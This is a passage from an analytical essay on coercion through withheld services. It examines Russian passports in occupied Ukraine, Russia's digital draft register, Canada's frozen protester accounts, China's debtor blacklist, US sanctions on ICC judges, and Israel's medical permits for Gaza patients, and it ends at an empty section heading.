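Russia's interior ministry claimed in March 2025 that 3.5 million residents of the occupied territories had received Russian passports, according to EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service. A year earlier, Ukraine's human rights ombudsman, Dmytro Lubinets, had said that "almost 100%" of the people still living there had them. That two enemy governments agree the number is very high makes it more believable, but both had reasons to exaggerate. Russia could use a high number to show that residents accepted its rule, and Ukraine could use it to show how severe the coercion was. Some residents were also still holding out after September 2025, since hospitals were turning away people without Russian passports.

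These figures exclude people who left. Natalia Zhyvohliad, a mother of nine from a suburb of Berdyansk, told Hinnant and colleagues that about half of the 3,500 people in her town had fled or been deported. If 500 people leave a town of 1,000 and 490 of those who stay take passports, 98 percent of the remaining residents have complied, but only 49 percent of the original population. Russia has also offered very cheap mortgages to Russians who move to the occupied regions, and these newcomers already have passports.

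### Denial or violence?

In some of the testimony, denial alone was enough to make people accept a passport. The UN's human rights monitors in Ukraine recorded the case of a man they call Mykola, who arrived at a hospital with an acute hernia. A doctor told him, "If you want to live, get a passport," and he got one. Another man held out for months until doctors told him he would get no more insulin. Ivan, who lives in Mariupol and has HIV, told the BBC that he took the papers because he had no other way to get his pills.

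Other people gave in to violence. Vyacheslav Ryabkov, a welder in the Kherson region, applied for a passport after soldiers beat him a third time and broke two of his ribs. The UN also quoted a man whom Russian security officers had tortured for several days and then threatened to take back to the same place unless he got a passport.

Many people faced both denial and threats of force. A mother in the Kherson region whom the monitors call Olha heard from her employer that she would lose her job if she refused to get a passport. She kept delaying until officials threatened to place her two sons in state custody, and then she gave in. That was a threat of force, because someone would have had to come and take the boys. Zhyvohliad held out while soldiers pounded on her door and threatened to deport her. She applied only after the local school had made her two eldest sons register for the draft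 and told them to get passports or explain themselves to the security services.

These accounts are good evidence that losing a service can be enough to make someone comply, particularly someone who is ill, but they can't be used to estimate how common this was. Physicians for Human Rights, an American organisation, and its partners recorded at least 15 incidents up to September 2023 in which people were refused care without a Russian passport or pressed to get one to be treated. The organisation says its counts are almost certainly too low because investigators could not work in the occupied areas. Fifteen incidents are few next to 3.5 million passports, but a single refusal could persuade a whole town to get passports if people heard about it.

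Russian soldiers were already in many of these towns in the spring of 2022, when citizenship became easier to get and apparently few people wanted it. Most people took passports after the authorities had tied aid, pensions and medicine to them. If the presence of soldiers had been enough, more people should have applied at the start, so denial probably had some effect of its own. It is impossible to say how much, because Russia also added threats of prison and deportation over the same period. People may also have lost hope of liberation as the occupation went on. The occupiers mocked those who refused passports as "waiters", meaning people waiting for Ukraine to liberate them.

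Force also made the denial harder to escape. In 2023, a woman in Melitopol could still find a doctor who treated her in secret and kept her records outside the hospital. That year, Ukraine's government was still paying 143 of the 364 health facilities registered in occupied territory. But the occupiers ordered one hospital to close because its staff would not take Russian citizenship, and by early 2024 a researcher at Physicians for Human Rights said that treatment without a Russian passport had become impossible. Employers also helped enforce the passport requirement. A nurse's supervisor in the Kherson region said she had orders to report every week on which staff had passports. At a hospital in the Zaporizhzhia region, managers warned an engineer that he could be dismissed, and later that he could be "taken to a basement".

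An actor without soldiers might be able to block a pension, but it could not have driven the Ukrainian state out of these regions. Denial worked as well as it did because Russia's conquest had removed most of the outside suppliers.

Ukraine's response made it easier to comply. Its foreign ministry advised people to leave if they could but added, "If you need to take some papers — take them." Officials say Ukraine does not treat having a Russian passport as a crime or as evidence of collaboration. This brings the expected reprisal, rK in the earlier inequality, close to zero, so denial had much less to outweigh than it would where a rival punishes people for complying.

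Accepting a Russian passport was also dangerous, since Russia can draft its citizens. According to a UN report that Hinnant and colleagues cite, Russia had conscripted at least 30,000 men from Crimea by the end of 2023. Giving in did not make Ryabkov safe, and it gave soldiers a reason to ask more of him. They caught him again three months after his passport photograph and beat him unconscious, demanding to know why he wasn't fighting for them now that he had a passport.

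Russia got mostly compliance. Oleksiy, another Mariupol resident, took a Russian passport in 2022 but kept his Ukrainian one and says he will always love Ukraine. Some people used their Russian passports to leave. Zhyvohliad wanted hers to get through the last Russian checkpoint before Ukrainian-held territory, and Ryabkov and his mother also got out with theirs.

### Russia's electronic draft register

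Russia also withholds services from its own citizens to make them report for military service. Officials previously had to hand a man his draft papers in person, so he could avoid the draft by not being found. A law of April 2023 allowed enlistment offices to send summonses through Gosuslugi, the state's online services portal, and created a national register of men eligible to serve. Stanovaya (2023), in *Russia’s New Conscription Law Brings the Digital Gulag Much, Much Closer*, argued that constitutional rights were coming to depend on a person's status in a digital system, and that exclusion from it would mean "social death". She was writing about plans, as the register was not fully running until two years later.

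*4.3.3. Delivery of conscription summonses*, a page from the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), explains how the law works. A man may not leave Russia from the day the enlistment office enters his summons in the register. After seven days the summons legally counts as delivered, whether or not he has read it. If he has not appeared within 20 days of the date on it, he also loses the right to drive, take out loans, register property or vehicles, and register as a sole trader. He can get these restrictions lifted by reporting.

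The travel ban therefore begins before the man has disobeyed anyone and works more as a barrier than a punishment. Only the later limits exactly fit the definition of selective denial. The two also differ in enforcement, because somebody has to stop a man at the border, whereas a property registry can simply reject his form.

The state has other ways to pressure these men. In October 2023 it raised the maximum fine for ignoring a summons tenfold, to 30,000 rubles, as Meduza's *Putin dismisses talk of another mobilization as ‘nonsense.’* (2026) reports. Reservists who ignore a mobilisation summons still face no criminal charge, although The Moscow Times (2024) reports that conscripts can face up to two years in prison. The Moscow Times (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 police also seized men outside a supermarket, after a school reunion and during supposed identity checks, and pressed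 them to enlist.

### Which of the limits are real

For a long time, most of the limits were not enforced. In November 2024, conscripts in Moscow received notices barring them from leaving the country. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Moscow conscripts issued notices barring them from leaving the country* (2024) quotes a group that advises conscripts, which called the notices "nothing more than intimidation" and knew of nobody the authorities had actually restricted. The register became fully operational in May 2025. IStories (2025), a Russian investigative outlet, reported the first travel ban that September, but a rights group, the Movement of Conscientious Objectors, doubted that the case was genuine because the documents named no enlistment office. In October 2025, one of the group's lawyers, Artem Klyga, told the EUAA that the travel ban was still the only limit in use.

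That changed in 2026. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, reports that a man in Kaliningrad ignored a summons in November 2025 to update his details, and that about 20 days after the date he missed, the system produced a decision to impose further limits. Rights groups call this the first known case. RFE/RL's *Риск перестал быть теоретическим* (2026) describes several others. Officials refused to register one man's sale of a flat in Krasnoyarsk and another man's business in Kabardino-Balkaria, and a conscript from the Lipetsk region could not refinance a loan secured on his flat.

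The system also missed people. One conscript already under restrictions still registered as self-employed and kept driving a taxi. Darya Berg of Idite Lesom, an organisation that helps Russians avoid the war, said in July that some restrictions still existed only in the register. Klyga knew of about five to seven travel bans a month. Even if the real number were a hundred times higher, it would be at most 8,400 a year, in a country that planned to draft 261,000 men in 2026.

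Border guards became much stricter in August, amid rumours of a new mobilisation. *In Russia, conscripts are increasingly not allowed to leave the country* reports figures from the organisation Idite Lesom on conscripts who had asked it for help and then tried to leave directly from Russia. Guards turned back nine of the 50 recorded by 18 August (18 percent), and 14 of the 23 recorded between 19 and 31 August (61 percent). Men who already expect trouble are more likely to contact the organisation, so the rate for all conscripts may be much lower. This bias may not explain the sudden rise, although the rumours could have changed who asked for help.

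The state has also been closing ways around the ban. Belarus, which Russians had used as a transit route, announced in April that it would stop men Russia had barred from travelling, according to The Moscow Times' *Belarus Closes Transit Route for Russian Military Conscripts* (2026). Idite Lesom knew of 11 attempts through Belarus, seven of which failed. In October, Meduza's *Russian men of draft age could be denied passports for foreign travel* (2026) reported interior ministry materials under which officials could reject passport applications from draft-age men without a military ID.

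By late 2026, the travel ban was in regular but uneven use. The limits on property, business and loans had affected a number of known individuals. There was least evidence that anyone enforced the driving ban.

Mistakes were common among the known cases. One man found no ban in the register before a flight to Yerevan, but guards turned him back, and the ban appeared minutes later. A conscript from Novosibirsk got his ban cancelled, but guards stopped him again two days later because their own system had not changed. *Mobilization in Russia for Aug. 30-Sept. 6, 2026* (2026), a briefing by the Conflict Intelligence Team, which follows the Russian military, describes a reservist from the Rostov region who had answered a summons in November 2025. The register recorded that he had failed to appear, and guards barred him from leaving, although the law does not allow such bans on reservists. Cases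 like these raise q in the inequality, because the men lost access even though they had done what the state asked or had at least cleared their records.

### Do more men report?

Nobody has published figures on how many men answer their summonses, so the most important question about the register remains open. The official draft totals can't be used to settle it. Russia said it called up 135,000 men in autumn 2025, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia completes 135,000 autumn conscription as Putin sets 261,000 target for 2026* (2025). But Putin sets draft targets by decree, and the army could meet them by sending more summonses or holding more raids while the share of men who report stays the same. Russia also switched to a year-round draft in January 2026, as EUAA's *4.2. Conscription* explains, so even good attendance figures would mix the effects of the register with those of the year-round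 draft.

Some men do report because of the limits. Vitaly, from Khabarovsk, had been exempt from ordinary service for ten years because of poor eyesight when he received a summons to confirm his details, with a warning about the limits that would start after 20 days. He told RFE/RL that he went because he had no other option. Officials updated his file, gave him an advertisement for a military contract and let him go.

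Others take more of a risk by reporting. CIT's *Mobilization in Russia for Oct. 7-9, 2025* (2025) says officials sometimes try to draft men who come in for a data check. Suppose a conscript would give up twelve months' income to avoid a year in the army, and thinks reporting carries a 50 percent chance of one. Staying away is then worth six months' income to him. If he rarely drives and doesn't need a loan, the limits may be only as bad for him as losing two months' income, and he will stay away even if he is certain to face them. A man who drives for a living or urgently needs to sell a flat could lose far more than six months' income, so he might report. The same limits therefore put much more pressure on some men than on others, and the pressure has little to do with how much the army wants them.

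Men can also respond to the summons without either obeying or ignoring it. PBS News' *Some Russians flee country, citing Ukraine war draft fears* (2026) reports that some left the country in 2026 amid rumours of mobilisation. The number doing civilian instead of military service rose from 2,722 to 3,387 in a year, although that is still only about 1 percent of conscripts, and draft boards reject most applications. Fear of the war could explain either trend even if the register had no effect.

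Even a clear rise in attendance would not prove that denial works, because the register also made it much harder for a man to avoid receiving a summons. Some of those who now report may be men the old system never reached, who would have gone if they had received a summons.

### Canada's frozen accounts

In early 2022, protesters against Covid-19 restrictions used trucks to block central Ottawa and several border crossings. The Canadian government declared an emergency on 14 February and then ordered banks to stop serving people who took part in the blockades. It demanded only that the protesters go home. Police passed names to the banks, which froze about 280 accounts holding roughly 8 million Canadian dollars.

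Police began clearing central Ottawa on 18 February, and the protest was over by the 20th. A protester who drove away on the 17th may have feared losing access to his bank account, being arrested or losing his truck. Because the freezes and the police operation came within days of each other and targeted the same people, the end of the protest does not show what the freezes achieved. Force could end a blockade without the freezes, since police had cleared the Ambassador Bridge, a major crossing to the United States, on 13 February, before the freezes began.

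Canadian institutions have argued mostly about whether the measures were lawful. The public inquiry led by Judge Paul Rouleau concluded in February 2023 that the government had met the legal threshold for declaring an emergency. The Federal Court ruled in January 2024 that it had not, and that the financial measures had violated the constitutional protection against unreasonable search and seizure. To estimate the effect of the freezes, researchers would need to know when each protester left, and compare protesters whose accounts were frozen with others parked nearby who faced the same police but kept access to their money.

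### China's list of people who ignore court judgments

Since 2013, China's courts have kept a public list of people who can obey a judgment, usually an order to pay a debt, but refuse to. People on the list cannot buy plane tickets or seats on high-speed trains. Denial is better suited to enforcing these judgments than to enforcing a draft summons, because a court has already established what the person owes, and paying gets him off the list without exposing him to anything worse.

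Chinese officials have reported that millions of people paid their debts after being listed, but such totals include people who would have paid anyway. If 30 of every 100 listed debtors pay within a year, but 20 of them would have paid without the list, then the list has changed the behaviour of ten. The courts can also seize a debtor's property or detain him, and he may fear those measures more than losing access to fast trains.

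It would be more useful to compare debtors who owed similar amounts and faced the same risk of seizure and detention, but whom a court listed at different times. It would also help to compare frequent flyers with debtors who rarely or never left their home town. If the frequent flyers paid much sooner after being listed, the travel ban would probably be the reason. If both groups paid at the same rate, public shame, fear of detention or ordinary debt collection would be the more likely reason.

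## What denial achieves from a distance

Since 2025, the United States has tried to change the decisions of the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries people for war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide in the Dutch city of The Hague, by cutting its judges and prosecutors off from banks, card networks and technology companies. Few real cases come closer to selective denial without armed presence, because the United States has no soldiers or police in The Hague. Russia, by contrast, already had soldiers in occupied Ukraine when it made people there take Russian passports to get pensions and medicine. A 2002 American law lets the president use any necessary means to free Americans whom the court detains, but no president has used it.

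The dispute is about the court's jurisdiction. Its founding statute lets it prosecute atrocity crimes committed on the territory of a member state, whatever the nationality of the accused. Afghanistan is a member, so American troops who served there could face charges even though the United States never joined. In November 2024 the court also issued arrest warrants for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, over the war in Gaza. Israel is not a member either. Both men reject the accusations.

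### From single judges to the whole court

Donald Trump first sanctioned ICC officials in 2020, and Joe Biden lifted those sanctions after taking office. According to JURIST's *US State Department imposes sanctions on four ICC officials* (2025), Trump signed a new order on 6 February 2025 in response to the warrants for Netanyahu and Gallant. The order lets the government add court officials to the Treasury's list of blocked people, which freezes any property the officials have in the United States and bars Americans from doing business with them.

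The US government sanctioned the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, almost immediately, and four judges in June 2025. In August it added the judges Kimberly Prost of Canada and Nicolas Guillou of France, along with both deputy prosecutors, according to JURIST's *US imposes new round of sanctions on ICC officials*. It sanctioned two more judges that December, according to Associated Press' *Rubio hits 2 more International Criminal Court judges with sanctions* (2025).

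Prost and two other sanctioned judges sued the American government in Manhattan on 24 June 2026. In July, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a campaign to dismantle the International Criminal Court. *US Sanctions 2 More International Criminal Court Officials* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) records that on 18 August the government sanctioned the court's president, Tomoko Akane of Japan, and a senior trial lawyer, Abdoulaye Seye. Thirteen people were then under sanctions, including nine of the court's 18 judges. An American judge had ruled against Prost and the other two plaintiffs by late November, according to *International judges trying to overrule Trump get thwarted by one American jurist* (Unruh, 2026), an article on the partisan website WorldNetDaily.

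On 9 October 2026 the government listed the court itself. Lee (2026), in *US hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions*, quotes Rubio's ultimatum: "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC." The listing cuts the court off from dollars, financial services and American technology firms, but those firms have six months to end their dealings with it. IANS's *US sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026) describes the delay as an opportunity for a diplomatic settlement. The six months end on 7 April 2027, so by December 2026 the sanctions had not yet taken full effect on the court itself, although some individuals had been under sanctions for nearly two years.

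### How a listing spreads

The order directly binds only people and companies under American jurisdiction. An American bank must freeze a listed judge's money, and an American software company must close her account. Wilful violators can face up to 20 years in prison. The effects reach Europe quickly because many European services depend on American ones, which is the chokepoint effect applied to individuals. Visa and Mastercard are American, so a card from a Dutch bank stops working if it runs on either network. Dollar payments between two foreign banks usually pass through a bank in New York, which has to block them.

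Many foreign firms also comply when no American law requires it, which lawyers call over-compliance. The order allows the government to list anyone who gives a listed person material support, and bankers remember that the French bank BNP Paribas agreed in 2014 to pay almost $9 billion for handling dollar payments for sanctioned customers. Suppose a bank earns $200 a year from a judge's account and sees a one-in-a-million chance each year that keeping it will lead to a billion-dollar penalty. The expected loss is $1,000 a year, so the bank is better off closing the account, even if its lawyers think keeping it would be legal.

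Prost met this problem when she tried to send a wedding gift from the Netherlands to a couple in Britain. She sent euros to be converted into pounds, and the payment was blocked. Novara Media's *ICC Judge Loses Access to Funds in UK Due to US Sanctions* (2026) reports that she blamed over-compliance and asked the British authorities for help. By her account, they told her the decision was up to private industry. Britain was one of nine countries that had publicly condemned the sanctions in October.

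Banks and technology firms are the best evidence that denial can produce compliance from a distance. The government did not have to list them or send anyone to their offices. Their choice was also easy, because dropping one customer loses them almost nothing and defying the United States could ruin them. But the threat ultimately rests on force. American police and courts can reach a bank's New York branch, its executives when they travel, and its assets in the United States. The government did not need an armed presence near the judges because it had this power over the companies that served them.

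The effect of denial also depends on which country imposes it. According to *US imposes new sanctions on ICC president, senior lawyer* (Shelton, 2026), Russia is the only other country to have sanctioned Akane. As a Japanese judge living in the Netherlands, she probably uses few services that depend on Russia, so its sanctions should trouble her much less than those of the US.

Over-compliance makes the penalty heavier but may also weaken the promise of relief. A bank that closed an account out of caution has no duty to reopen it once the United States removes the customer from its list. A judge could therefore remain cut off for some time after giving in, which gives her less reason to do so.

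### What the judges lost and what they did

The three judges call a listing a "financial death penalty" in their lawsuit, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court judges sue US to overturn sanctions listing* (2026). They can no longer use credit cards or some banking services. Prost could not use Google Maps on a visit to London. She has also told reporters that e-books she had bought disappeared from her device and that Alexa stopped answering her. Guillou told *Le Monde* in November 2025 that Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal had closed his accounts, and that Expedia had cancelled his booking at a hotel in France, his own country.

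These losses are a serious nuisance and sometimes humiliating, but the judges kept their salaries, homes and jobs. All eight judges listed in 2025 were still in office in August 2026, as were both deputy prosecutors. The court then counted nine sanctioned judges among the 18 serving, according to ABC57's *US sanctions ICC president and senior prosecutor*, and the ninth was Akane. No listed judge is publicly known to have withdrawn from a case because of the sanctions. Khan lost his post in 2026, but over allegations of sexual misconduct.

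A listed judge could do little to regain access. Prost says the United States listed her for a 2020 ruling that authorised the Afghanistan investigation. She cannot reverse that ruling on her own. Leaving office doesn't automatically end a listing either, since the court still counted Khan among those under sanctions after he left. Five of the nine listed judges will finish their nine-year terms in March 2027. The sanctions therefore make more sense as a warning to future judges than as a way to change the minds of present ones.

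People who worked with the court yielded more readily. The 2020 sanctions forced human rights experts to stop helping it, according to the ACLU's *Human Rights Advocates Sue Trump Administration Over Sanctions Targeting ICC*. News reports in May 2025 said six senior officials had left the court over fears of sanctions and two American rights groups had stopped working with it. These people often had other work to turn to, and the Americans among them risked prosecution at home. In July 2026 two American advocacy organisations sued, arguing that the sanctions interfered with their work for Palestinian rights, according to JURIST's *Rights groups take Trump Administration to court over sanctions* (2026).

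It is harder to tell whether cases slowed. The court took custody of the former Philippine president, Rodrigo Duterte, in March 2025 and convicted a Sudanese militia leader that October. In October 2026 it unsealed arrest warrants for four senior Taliban leaders. The warrants for Netanyahu and Gallant were still in force in November. The court could still have worked more slowly than it would have without sanctions, because investigators had lost some of their outside help. Nobody has published a comparison of how long similar steps took before and after the listings, and there would be no public record of a warrant that prosecutors chose not to request.

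### Did the court give way over Afghanistan?

On 12 November 2026, five weeks after the whole court was listed, its judges closed the part of the Afghanistan investigation that could have involved American troops. Washington had wanted this outcome, at least for Afghanistan, and lawyers found the way the judges reached it odd.

*Pre-Trial Chamber II of the ICC Closes (or Attempts to Close?)* (2026), an EJIL:Talk! post by the legal scholars Priya Urs and Miles Jackson, explains that the court's regulations let judges close an investigation after the prosecutor has told them that no further work is likely. The prosecutors appear not to have given this notice, and they wrote in August that they did not expect to give it while the dispute continued. Apparently on their own initiative, the judges had already ordered the prosecutors to move the Taliban cases into a separate investigation, and the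 prosecutors' appeals against that order were pending.

Rawadari's *The ICC Must Reverse the Closure of the Original Afghanistan Situation* (2026), a statement by Afghan civil society and victims' groups, adds that on 11 November the appeals judges had given victims' representatives until 3 December to comment. The other judges closed the investigation the next day.

There are also good reasons to doubt that sanctions caused the ruling. The order to split the investigation dates from 15 July, almost three months before the listing of the whole court, although well after the first listings of judges. The inquiry into American troops had been dormant since Khan gave it lower priority in 2021. The judges also closed the inquiry into the Afghan branch of Islamic State, which the United States had no obvious wish to protect. According to Reuters' *Judges close part of ICC Afghanistan investigations*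 (2026), they said prosecutors had not shown they could investigate effectively outside the Taliban cases. ABC News' *International Criminal Court limits Afghanistan investigation to Taliban crimes* (2026) notes that the ruling mentions "significant limitations" on gathering evidence but does not elaborate.

Sanctions may have influenced the judges, but the public record is not enough to establish that they did. If the ruling was a concession, the judges gave up little. It ended an inquiry that nobody was actively pursuing, left the Israeli warrants in place and did not change the statute. The prosecutors have appealed. Afghan organisations that had given the court evidence, often at considerable personal risk, lost more than the judges did and may be less willing to help next time.

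The court's member states have so far agreed to talk without agreeing to the American demands. At their annual meeting on 7 December 2026, all 125 approved a resolution that creates a contact group of up to 11 states, whose immediate priority is to get the sanctions lifted. Reuters' *ICC states adopt resolution for trying to mitigate or delay US sanctions* (2026) reports that the meeting did not adopt American demands to limit the court's power to investigate political and military leaders. Kyra Wigard, a professor of international law, told Reuters that nothing in the resolution lets the group trade away an investigation or rewrite the statute. The threat has clearly got the members' attention, but whether it achieves more may depend on what happens after 7 April.

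### Finding another supplier

In the worked example, denial stopped working once a substitute cut the loss from twelve months' income to four. The court and its judges have looked for several kinds of substitutes, with mixed results.

Software seems to be the easiest service to replace. After Khan lost access to his Microsoft email account in 2025, he moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft said that it had not stopped serving the court as a whole, but in autumn 2025 the court decided to replace Microsoft's office programs with openDesk, a package from a German government-owned company. An organisation can therefore start preparing before it loses a service. Nobody has published an assessment of how well openDesk works at the court, and an office package does not replace everything the court may buy from American companies. The six-month grace period leaves room for a settlement, but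 it also gives the court more time to move, which weakens the eventual penalty.

The court could even replace its meeting place. It had planned to hold the 2026 assembly of its member states at the United Nations in New York, where sanctions and visa restrictions would have kept some people away. In September the members' representatives moved it to The Hague, according to the ICC's *Twenty-fifth session of the Assembly of States Parties* (2026).

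Banking is harder. Prost could evidently still send euros from the Netherlands, but a bank at the other end refused the money. Guillou has said that some European banks also close the accounts of listed people. A supplier outside the United States helps little if it fears American penalties as much as an American one does. Cash works well enough for groceries, but people can't use it to pay for a hotel room online or easily send a gift abroad.

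Russia's experience after 2014 gives a better idea of what a substitute for the card networks requires. Visa and Mastercard stopped serving several Russian banks that year, and the government built a national payment system in response, with its own card, Mir. When the two companies left Russia in March 2022, the cards that Russian banks had already issued stopped working abroad but kept working inside the country, because domestic payments no longer ran through the companies' systems. Several Turkish banks accepted Mir but dropped it in September 2022, after the United States warned that they might face sanctions themselves. A large state with eight years to prepare could therefore protect its residents at home but not when they travelled. A judge has no such resources, although the European Union might build something similar for her.

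Legal protection has helped Americans more than it has helped the judges. The United States constitution protects free speech, and in July 2025 a federal judge in Maine stopped the government from enforcing the new order against two human rights advocates who wanted to keep working with the court. The European Union's blocking statute forbids companies to obey foreign sanctions, but only those the Union has added to the statute's annex. In November 2025, Guillou was still asking for it to cover the court's case.

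The statute might not have saved his accounts. In 2018 the European Union extended it to the renewed American sanctions on Iran, but large companies such as Total and Maersk still left Iran, because they had far more to lose in the American market than a European fine was likely to cost them. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that a company may end a contract with a sanctioned customer without giving a reason, but if the evidence suggests that it was obeying American sanctions, it must prove that it was not. France, Germany and Britain also set up a company, INSTEX, so that firms could trade with Iran without using dollars. It completed one transaction, a sale of medical goods, before its owners closed it in 2023.

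These cases suggest that substitutes weaken denial most when the new supplier does not depend on the actor that cut people off. A German software package meets that condition better than a European bank with a branch in New York.

### How often targeted sanctions work

One case cannot show whether the judges' defiance is typical. The most useful wider comparison is the Targeted Sanctions Consortium's study of United Nations sanctions from 1991 to 2013. Thomas Biersteker, Sue Eckert and Marcos Tourinho present its main results in *Targeted Sanctions* (2016). The consortium divided 23 sets of sanctions into 63 episodes, each a period in which the goals and measures stayed much the same.

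One study of United Nations sanctions distinguished attempts to change what a target did, to constrain the target by depriving it of money, weapons or freedom to travel, and to signal disapproval. It counted an episode as effective only if the United Nations largely achieved its aim and the sanctions contributed to the result. By that standard, sanctions changed behaviour in about 10 percent of the episodes and constrained the target in a little over a quarter.

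The difference matters because constraint does not require the target to cooperate. Rubio wanted both cooperation and constraint. He told the court to end its threats, which would take a decision by its judges, prosecutors or member states. He also spoke of "crippling its ability to operate", which would take no such decision. If the court could no longer pay its staff after April 2027, American policy would have constrained it without any judge having obeyed. That result could satisfy an actor that only wants to disable its opponents, but not one that needs helpers.

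Even the 10 percent figure doesn't isolate the effect of denial, because the United Nations usually combined its sanctions with negotiations, and often with peacekeeping troops. The sanctions mostly targeted governments, armed groups and people connected with them, rather than judges or ordinary bank customers.

Estimates for economic sanctions in general are higher, but force may explain part of the difference. In the 2007 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and colleagues judged 34 percent of 204 cases at least partly successful. They scored both the result and the contribution of sanctions from 1 to 4, multiplied the scores, and counted 9 or more as a success. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), the political scientist Robert Pape reviewed the 40 successes in an earlier edition and accepted only five. He argued that the direct or indirect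 use of force had settled 18 of the others. Pape's standard was strict, since he did not count modest concessions, but his finding fits the view that people often credit denial with results achieved by force.

The newer Global Sanctions Data Base covers well over a thousand cases. It is less suitable for this question because its success ratings are based largely on official statements, and governments tend to report that their policies worked.

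Sanctions on individuals do sometimes change behaviour. In April 2018 the United States listed the Russian businessman Oleg Deripaska and his companies, including EN+, the group whose president stepped down that year in the hope of a waiver. Deripaska agreed to cut his stake in EN+ from about 70 percent to below 45 percent, and in January 2019 the Treasury lifted the sanctions on the group, though not those on him. The Treasury had made a precise demand and could check whether he had met it, and the companies stood to lose most of their foreign business. A judge told to stop threatening Americans has no equally clear way to comply, and would damage her reputation for independence by trying.

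### Targets who resist and threats that nobody records

The ICC's judges are a hard test for denial because they are unusually committed. States elect them partly for their independence, and a judge who changed a ruling to get her credit card back would lose her colleagues' respect and perhaps her career. Judges can also hire lawyers and ask ambassadors for help. In terms of the earlier inequality, they gain a lot from defying the United States and lose less than an ordinary person would. A freelance interpreter who depended on PayPal for her income might stop working for the court within a week. The judges' behaviour is therefore weak evidence of how most people would respond.

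The same problem affects datasets of sanctions, because governments mostly sanction people who did not give in to threats. Suppose a government threatens 100 people with sanctions and 40 of them quietly do what it wants. It sanctions the other 60, and six of them later give in. A researcher who studied only the people sanctioned would find a success rate of 10 percent, although 46 of the original 100 complied.

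Drezner's *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003) found that many disputes ended at the threat stage, and that these threats produced larger concessions than imposed sanctions did. But he could count only the threats that left some record. At the ICC, quiet compliance could include a lawyer who never applied for a job, an expert who declined to testify, or a prosecutor who decided a case against an American was not worth the trouble. Khan cited problems with evidence when he gave the inquiry into American troops lower priority in 2021. The United States had lifted its first sanctions a few months earlier, and outsiders cannot tell whether he was also considering the risk of new ones.

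Counting everyone who steps back would overstate the effect of sanctions, since some people would have declined the job or dropped the case anyway. Recruitment records would help to tell them apart from people deterred by sanctions. If sanctions deter people, applications to the ICC should have fallen more after February 2025 than applications to other international courts in The Hague, and fallen most among people with American citizenship, or with savings or relatives in the United States. The court could check this in its own files without asking anyone to admit to being afraid.

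## From obedience to active help

An official can check whether a woman has taken a Russian passport by asking to see it, but he cannot easily tell if she has shared everything she knows about her neighbours. Denial of services should therefore produce compliance more readily than active help, even when people stand to lose the same thing.

Suppose an operator blocks medical treatment for 100 patients until each provides useful information, but only ten have any. Five of the ten tell the truth, and half of the other 90 make something up. The operator receives 50 reports, and only five are true. Threatening a greater loss might bring in more true reports, but probably more false ones too. The operator needs another source, such as a second informer or a camera, to tell true reports from false ones.

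Israel's permit system for Palestinians is the closest real-world test of selective denial. Israeli authorities can let one person work, travel or see a medical specialist and refuse another, and they want information about armed groups. They also have soldiers and prisons, so the case can't show what permits would achieve alone.

### How Israel grants permits

From 1972 a general permit let most Palestinians from the occupied territories enter Israel freely. In 1991 Israel began to require individual permits. Physicians for Human Rights-Israel's *Behind Closed Doors* (2006) explains that Palestinians apply through district offices of the Civil Administration, a military body, and that the Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service, can veto any application. A work permit normally also required an Israeli employer.

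The Shin Bet can bar someone because of specific information or because he fits a profile. Young, unmarried men, students, former detainees and relatives of people shot by Israeli forces counted as greater risks. Applicants received no written reason. An Associated Press report describes a quarry owner, Mohammed Thawabta, who had renewed his trader's permit for seven years before the Shin Bet blocked him without explanation. He sold $1.7 million of cut stone a year, some of it to Israeli customers.

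Medical permits for people in Gaza took more steps, which Yaron (2008) describes in *Holding Health to Ransom*, a study for Physicians for Human Rights-Israel (PHR-Israel). A hospital doctor referred the patient, a medical committee approved the referral, and the Palestinian health ministry arranged funding and an appointment. Palestinian coordinators then sent the papers to Israeli officials at the Erez crossing, who passed them to the Shin Bet, whose opinion almost always decided whether the patient got a permit.

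After Hamas seized Gaza in June 2007, the crossing into Egypt closed, and Israel soon allowed only patients and their escorts to leave through Erez. So patients became almost the only Gazans whom Shin Bet officers could regularly meet face to face. Israel refused 10 percent of patients' requests in the first half of 2007 and 35 percent in the first half of 2008. Israeli officials replied that 15,148 people left for treatment in 2007, up from 9,520 in 2006. The refusal rate and the number of people leaving could both rise because referrals through Erez doubled after the Egyptian crossing closed.

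### Treatment in exchange for information

From July 2007, patients who had received permits reported that officers took them away at the crossing and questioned them in an underground room. The officers asked about relatives, neighbours and members of armed groups. PHR-Israel collected 32 such testimonies and published 11. The patients said officers had made treatment depend on informing, sometimes openly and sometimes by implication.

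One man with Hodgkin's lymphoma needed a scan at a fixed time because the radioactive material for it decays quickly. He testified that an interrogator told him his cancer would spread to his brain and added, "As long as you don't help us, wait for Rafah Crossing." Rafah, the crossing into Egypt, was closed. The officers let him through after ten hours, too late for the scan. Another patient said an officer gave her a phone number to call if she heard of planned attacks and promised her treatment at a leading Israeli hospital if she did as he said.

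The Shin Bet denied all this. Izenberg and Katz, in The Jerusalem Post, quote it as saying that it does not make humanitarian permits conditional on any information except about the applicant's medical condition. It said the questioning assessed how dangerous each applicant was, and pointed to a woman with a medical permit whom guards had caught wearing an explosive belt at Erez in June 2005. Israel's High Court noted the denial without ruling on the practice.

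The risk of attacks was real and could explain why an officer would ask a patient about her own contacts, but not why the officer would ask her to phone in reports about other people after her treatment. The testimonies are broadly consistent with one another, although PHR-Israel heard mainly from patients who had come to it for help.

Refusing did not always mean losing treatment for good. In 2005, according to Physicians for Human Rights-Israel, an officer offered a man with heart disease treatment and an Israeli identity card if he would turn in his two wanted brothers. He refused, and the officer promised he would never get the treatment. A month after PHR-Israel took up his case, Israel let him cross the border to Jordan. An intermediary who can get a decision reversed weakens denial much as an outside supplier does.

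Other patients avoided the choice. Yaron tells of a father of six with a malignant brain tumour whose brother falsely told PHR-Israel that he had died. The brother feared that officers would arrest the patient or get him to inform on relatives. The fear of arrest was reasonable, since Israel had detained several patients who came to the crossing for permits or questioning. Even a threat to a patient's life may not produce information if he would rather stay away from the officers making it.

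### The people who said yes

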